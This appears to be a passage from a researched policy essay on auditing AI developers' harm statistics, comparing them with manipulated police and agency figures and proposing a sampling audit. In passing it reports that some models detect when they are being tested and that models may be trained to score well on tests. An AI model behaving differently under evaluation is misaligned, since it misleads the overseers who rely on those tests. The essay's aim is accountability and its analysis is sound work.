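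Under the Act, the developer sends state officials a redacted copy of the audit report, which Cooley's summary describes more broadly as giving the report to the state. If officials ask to see the report, the developer can still redact trade secrets and security details, so in most cases only the auditor and the company will know what was removed. The audit also covers only duties about catastrophic risk, which Illinois defines in nearly the same words as New York, so the auditor would have no reason to check the records behind a figure on suicidal users.

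Other states are working on rules for auditors. According to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 account by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, California enacted two measures this year. One convenes working groups to write standards for "independent verification organisations", and the other sets up a public register and bars anyone not on it from selling AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license such organisations. A register can keep out incompetent auditors, but it may not ensure honesty, since Gujarat's auditors were dishonest despite being certified.

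The first big proposal in Congress was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page bill from June 2026. It would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, but would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. In July its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced a smaller bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The new bill's main parts include independent audits, incident reports and duties that grow with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

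OpenAI supports the bill's outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but says it lacks truly independent verification and a requirement that companies record each decision when they make it. Both criticisms matter for deployment figures. An auditor who arrives a year later can't reconstruct why a team moved a classifier's threshold if nobody wrote down the reason. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the national system will have the same weakness as the one in Illinois, even if its audits are called independent. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the auditors and paying them from a levy on the industry.

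Two rival plans would rely more on the government. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, while a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Developers would then have no say over who examines them. Resident evaluators could see how staff produce a figure much more easily than a visiting auditor could, although they could grow too close to the people they work beside. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three bills had become law by early December.

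Auditors will need standards, and the industry has started to write its own. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body of leading developers, set out how its members use outside assessors "where appropriate", so each member decides when to use them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also makes recommendations. Evaluators have their own forum and a first standard, which bars payment that depends on the findings. Brundage and colleagues prefer a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They leave open who should pay for the audits, but suggest looking at insurers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry levy. An industry body would be cheaper and quicker to set up, but developers would then write the definitions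 as well as report the results.

### Are the claims precise enough to audit?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks much of this is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' safety claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. For example, an auditor has nothing to measure if a developer states that it manages a risk responsibly. Cotra is writing about the risk that people lose control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the available tests.

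She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Readers could then judge the conclusions for themselves, rival developers could copy what works, and it would be harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Her example is METR's own investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR explained its methods at length but did not release its prompts or code.

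Brundage and colleagues concede part of this, since they also found that companies' claims were often too vague to verify. They propose letting auditors choose their own measures and criteria. An auditor can also refuse to sign off on a vague claim, which gives the company a reason to write a clearer one.

Cotra's objection applies less to deployment figures, which are more precise than the claims she has in mind. An auditor could check whether "0.15% of weekly users" is roughly right, unlike a statement such as "We take mental health seriously". Publishing the evidence would also be a poor substitute for an audit, because the evidence consists of private conversations about suicide, which someone has to read on the public's behalf. Her objection still has some force, since OpenAI has published the percentage without the detailed rule for deciding which users it includes, and an auditor would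 have to begin with that rule. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns more generally that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what their designers intend.

### Auditing one prevalence figure

The definition behind a percentage has to settle ambiguous cases before anyone sees the results. It should specify whether a novelist's scene or a question about a friend counts, whether one message is enough, and whether a person who returns every day for a week counts once or seven times. The auditor could test the definition by having two groups of clinicians apply it to the same 200 conversations. If the groups disagree about many of them, the definition is too vague for anyone to check the percentage.

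Next, the auditor should draw a random sample from the full list of accounts active in a given week. The developer should finalize that list before the draw so that nobody can alter it afterwards. The sample must also include people the classifier did not flag.

Real cases are rare among the users a classifier hasn't flagged, so it helps to sample more heavily where they are likely to be. Most classifiers give each user a score and flag those above a cut-off, so the auditor can sample extra users from just below it. In this example, with invented results, ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users and the classifier has flagged 0.15% of them.

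| Group | Users | Reviewed | Real cases found | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.2 million | 1,000 | 600 | 720,000 |
| Just below the cut-off | 2 million | 2,000 | 200 | 200,000 |
| Everyone else | 796.8 million | 10,000 | 0 | 0 to 240,000 |

The last row is a range because finding no cases among 10,000 people shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about three in 10,000, which could mean anywhere from zero to about 240,000 people. The true total is between 920,000 and 1.16 million, give or take about 45,000 for sampling error in the first two rows. That is 0.115% to 0.145% of users, so the published 0.15% would be a little high but fair.

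The same table gives the classifier's error rates. It caught 720,000 of the real cases (a sensitivity of 62% to 78%) and wrongly flagged 480,000 people (a specificity of about 99.94%). Readers could put these rates into the formula for rare events to correct later figures, as long as the developer kept the same classifier and its users didn't change much.

The clinicians should relabel all 13,000 cases in a mixed order, without knowing which ones the classifier had flagged. To check a trend, the auditor could mix in cases from an earlier period and hide the dates, so that a gradual change in the clinicians' standards could not be mistaken for a change among users.

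Reviewers make mistakes too, and when an event is rare, even a few mistakes can badly distort the estimate. If reviewers wrongly marked one ordinary user in 1,000 as suicidal, they would find ten false cases in the last group, which would inflate the overall estimate by about 800,000 people. Other clinicians should therefore confirm every positive case and re-read some of the negative ones. This precaution is reasonable because OpenAI's own clinicians often disagreed with one another.

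None of this is very expensive. Paying two clinicians $100 an hour to each spend ten minutes reading every user's week of conversations would cost about $430,000. That is within the estimated cost range for a level 1 audit of a single model.

Privacy is the hardest part, because users never agreed to let strangers read what they wrote. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes the tension between the access evaluators need and the secrets developers must protect. Here, the users' secrets matter more than the company's. Clinicians could read the conversations on secured machines at the developer's offices, with names and places removed, and take away only their counts. The Illinois Act already lets developers require on-site reading and restrict note-taking. Software that lets outsiders run an analysis without seeing the underlying data would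 be better still, but when Brundage and colleagues wrote, Anthropic and the UK institute had tried it only on small systems that were not in public use.

The auditor should check that removing personal details hasn't also removed the signs of distress. Reviewers must also have a way to alert the developer's safety staff if they come across someone in immediate danger. With those safeguards, the auditor could publish the definition, the table and the error rates without releasing any conversations.

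## How far does the comparison with agencies hold?

An audit like this is worth paying for only if there is a fair chance that the published figure is wrong in a way that suits the developer. The main reason to suspect so is an argument from analogy with police forces, hospitals and other public agencies:

1. An organisation that produces the figure by which others judge it has a motive to improve the figure without improving its work.
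2. Discretion over what counts gives it the means.
3. It is unlikely to get caught if outsiders can't see the records.
4. Many agencies in this position have skewed their figures.
5. AI developers are in the same position.
6. So AI developers probably skew their figures too.

There is good evidence that these conditions caused some of the misreporting, which strengthens the analogy. In Gujarat and China, false reporting fell sharply once the organisations under scrutiny no longer controlled the auditors or the readings. But AI developers are in the same position for only some of their figures, so the analogy does not hold for all of them.

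| Figure | Do others judge the developer by it? | Discretion over what counts | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs of suicidal planning | Yes | A great deal | No |
| Banned accounts | Yes, though a high count could be good or bad | A great deal | No |
| Self-harm test score | Yes | A great deal | Only with tests of their own |
| Score on public science questions | Yes | Little | Yes, by running the questions again |
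| Injury crashes of driverless cars | Yes | Some | Partly, through police and insurers |

Even for the figures in the top rows, the people who do the counting may not share the motive. In Washington, the commanders who had to explain a rise in robberies also supervised the officers who classified them. A developer's harm figure could matter a lot to its executives but not at all to the engineer who sets the classifier's cut-off. Outsiders don't know how developers reward these employees.

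Developers can also avoid a bad number more easily than police can, by not publishing one. Washington's police publish their totals every day, so a commander who wanted a better total had to change how individual incidents were classified. OpenAI doesn't have to repeat its estimate of how many of its users are suicidal, and it hasn't done so for more than a year. We should therefore expect developers to publish more selectively than police forces do, and to reclassify individual events less.

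### What outsiders can redo

Anyone can put prompts to a released AI product and compare the results with the advertisement. Police records don't allow this kind of check, because nobody can rerun a shift to see whether a different sergeant would have recorded a burglary. Workado sold a tool that it said could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates advertising, alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose text. If half the texts were human, random guessing would score about 50%. The FTC's final order bars Workado from claiming that its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence.

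Epoch AI could confirm developers' science scores for the same reason. Checking is harder before a release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that evaluators often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage cap. Some models also detect when someone is testing them, so test results may be a poor guide to how they behave in deployment. Even with unlimited access to a chatbot, evaluators couldn't measure how many of its users are suicidal.

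For applying a new definition to past years, a developer's stored conversations are a better record than most agencies have. A police report contains only what the officer chose to write, while a chat log contains the user's own words. If the developer has kept its logs, it can run a new classifier over last year's conversations as well as this year's, and clinicians could relabel a sample fairly cheaply. A developer therefore has little excuse for changing a definition without recalculating its earlier figures.

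The same convenience would make it easier for a developer to choose its definition after seeing the results, because a small team could do this without altering any records. Washington's commanders, by contrast, needed other officers to cooperate, and some of those officers later talked to investigators.

### When a false claim has consequences

The closest AI parallel to the agencies' misleading definitions comes from Presto Automation, which sold a voice-ordering system to drive-through restaurants. Presto told investors that the system had a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, which sounds as if software handled nearly every order alone. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. People Presto had hired in the Philippines and India entered every order in the first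 version built on its own technology, and about 70% in a more advanced version.

A restaurant could therefore have a non-intervention rate of 95% even if people handled all its orders. Presto's executives knew the term was confusing. In January 2023 one of them objected that the company was quoting investors a figure above 95% when the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto didn't explain the rate until late 2023, after learning the SEC was investigating. It then disclosed that even by its own definition the average was 85%, and that only some restaurants reached 95%.

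Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC took Presto's financial condition into account and imposed no fine. The order came three years after the first investor presentation the SEC criticised, and by then Nasdaq had moved to delist the company's shares. Such an order damages a company's reputation, but this one came too late to help people who had bought shares because of the 95% figure.

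The Texas attorney general's office has also challenged a company's figure for harmful errors. Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises hospital patients' records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 (a hallucination is a statement that an AI model makes up). The office said that this and a similar figure were "likely inaccurate". Pieces agreed to give accurate information about its products, but said the office's press release "dangerously misrepresents" the agreement, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*. The settlement doesn't prove that the rate was false. But if the rate was per summary, supporting it with 95% confidence would have required checking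 about 300,000 summaries without finding any severe errors. A company that advertises such a low rate should be able to say how many summaries it checked.

All three settlements involved fairly obscure companies, but the largest developers now face lawsuits too. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company had concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Eight states had filed consumer-protection suits by mid-October (Phillips, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*, 2026). California sued in November over what it calls deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

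These allegations are unproven. According to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, Florida's case is about how OpenAI marketed ChatGPT and what it failed to warn users about, not whether a published percentage was correct. The complaint cites chat logs connected to a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, so legal action can make some private conversations public. But lawyers choose the worst conversations they can find, so the logs can't be used to check a rate.

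### What agencies have that developers lack

The Presley Center (2026) describes two national sources of American crime figures. The FBI compiles crimes submitted by police forces, and a separate survey covers crimes that a representative sample of Americans say they suffered, whether or not they told the police. The two sources don't always match, and criminologists generally treat them as complementary. Still, if the police count fell sharply but the survey estimate did not, researchers would know to look for a reason.

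AI developers have no equivalent, and they share no standard definition of a user in crisis. Cotra sees a similar gap in the evidence on whether people could lose control of AI. She argues that the industry will probably need shared technical standards, and that no company's public safety claims cover all the important questions. Until such standards exist, critics can't accuse a developer of breaking a common definition and have to argue instead that the developer's own definition is a bad one.

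Freedom-of-information laws also let the public request many government records, but they seldom apply to private companies. When Airwars disputed the coalition's count of civilian deaths, it could match its own correspondence to declassified military assessments. OpenAI doesn't have to give journalists its detailed rule for identifying suicidal users.

AI developers' figures are also harder to check over time. Outsiders can search many years of a police force's crime figures for signs that the force shaped them, but AI developers often replace the product, the test or both before a long series exists.

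### Which way would a developer lean?

The analogy suggests that developers will understate harm. But organisations sometimes gain from overstating it, as the Border Patrol did when it counted one brawl in Texas as 126 assaults. The game-theoretic model in *Juking the Stats* (Gibilisco and Horz, 2026) allows for errors in both directions.

Gibilisco and Horz model an offender, who may commit a crime, and an enforcer, who chooses how hard to work and what to report. The enforcer cares about what others infer from its report, so it may misreport. The model can have more than one equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which neither player would gain by changing only their own. Gibilisco and Horz work out when the enforcer underreports crime and when it overreports it.

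A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how enforcers' wish to look diligent can bias their reports upward or downward. Suppose the public thinks half of all enforcers are diligent and believes what they report.

| What diligence does | Chance of finding a crime: diligent enforcer | Chance of finding a crime: lazy enforcer | Public belief that the enforcer is diligent, if it reports a crime | The same belief, if it reports none |
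|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly deters crime | 20% | 60% | 25% | 67% |
| Mainly uncovers crime | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |

An enforcer looks better if it hides crimes when diligence mainly deters crime, and if it exaggerates them when diligence mainly uncovers crime. Offenders' expectations can keep either situation going. If they expect a vigilant enforcer, they don't commit crimes, so a recorded crime looks like a failure. If they expect to get away with it, they go ahead, and a recorded crime shows that the enforcer was looking.

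For AI developers, then, the likely direction of bias depends on the figure. A high count of banned accounts can make Anthropic look vigilant, while a high count of suicidal users makes ChatGPT look dangerous to many readers. If the companies shaded these figures at all, they would more likely overstate the number of bans and understate the number of suicidal users. The model also fits bans better, because people who misuse a chatbot may react to enforcement, whereas people don't decide whether to have a mental-health crisis based on how closely they think OpenAI is watching.

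A developer could also gain from overstating danger in other ways. A frightening capability rating advertises a powerful model. A developer that already has expensive safeguards may have a reason to alarm lawmakers, because strict laws could cost its rivals more. An inflated starting figure also makes later progress look better. If a model's bad answers fall from 100 per 1,000 to 90, the true improvement is 10%, but a developer that first reported 120 can announce 25%. There is no evidence that a developer has inflated a figure for any of these reasons. However, OpenAI built some of its tests around cases that its older models handled badly, which can unintentionally inflate the starting figure and make later progress look better.

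In Gibilisco and Horz's model, making manipulation harder or riskier can increase misreporting. One possible reason is that people trust a figure more when they know it is hard or risky to fake, so a successful fake is more useful. Tougher checks don't always increase misreporting, which fell a great deal in Gujarat after a reform there. But that reform also changed who paid the auditors, which a fine for false figures would not do.

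Gibilisco and Horz also find that a policy's effect on actual crime will differ from its effect on reported crime, and can be larger or smaller. Suppose a new AI law cut reported incidents from 100 to 60 while actual incidents fell from 100 to 90. Lawmakers would see a 40% fall, but three quarters of it would come from less reporting.

Heavy scrutiny can also discourage people from looking for problems. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice* describes a model in which officers under too much scrutiny police less because they fear making false arrests. Crime then rises while reported crime falls. Lawsuits could likewise lead developers to stop estimating harm, unless the law required them to publish regular estimates.

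### The cases nobody caught

The agency cases show how manipulation works, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, since the public knows about Washington and Phoenix only because someone exposed them. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a theoretical paper on monitoring, points out that different intensities of monitoring can produce the same number of detections. If investigators expose five out of 100 agencies for skewing their figures, for example, they may have caught half of ten offenders or a tenth of 50.

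Researchers can partly avoid this problem by examining agencies that nobody has accused. Eckhouse (2020) does this for police departments, estimating manipulation from the rapes they record as unfounded. Broad checks elsewhere have had very different results. Nearly half of the Chinese cities that researchers tested individually seem to have under-reported pollution, whereas Kelman and Friedman found no sign of gaming in English hospitals. We can't infer a rate of misreporting for AI developers from either result, and economists may have studied China's readings because they already suspected a problem.

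The closest thing to a broad check on AI developers' figures is Epoch AI's comparison of science scores. The results were reassuring, but science scores are among the hardest figures for developers to shape. Nobody has made a similar comparison for figures on harm to users.

There is no public evidence that an AI developer has ordered staff to downgrade a harmful event to keep it out of a figure, as the commanders in Washington described. Presto is the closest case, but its executives left a misleading definition in place rather than reclassifying individual orders. Florida's unproven allegation that OpenAI suppressed safety warnings concerns a different kind of conduct.

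This absence is stronger evidence the more likely such an order would be to become public. Suppose we initially thought there was a 30% chance that a particular developer had given one. If there were an 80% chance that the public would have heard about it by now, hearing nothing should lower our estimate to about 8%. If that chance were only 10%, our estimate should fall only to about 28%.

The lower chance of exposure seems more realistic, although employees of AI companies do talk to reporters, as the dispute over OpenAI's economic research showed. Los Angeles police took ten years to admit that they had been misclassifying assaults, and OpenAI's estimates of users in distress are only 13 months old. Far fewer people probably work on those estimates than file police reports in a large city.

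A developer would also have less need to give such an order. In Washington, someone had to choose the lesser offence on each report, whereas a developer can remove thousands of conversations from a count by raising one cut-off. The engineer who raises it may sincerely want to reduce false alarms. An investigator should therefore ask for a dated history of the classifier's settings, and for the figure each setting would have produced on the same conversations.
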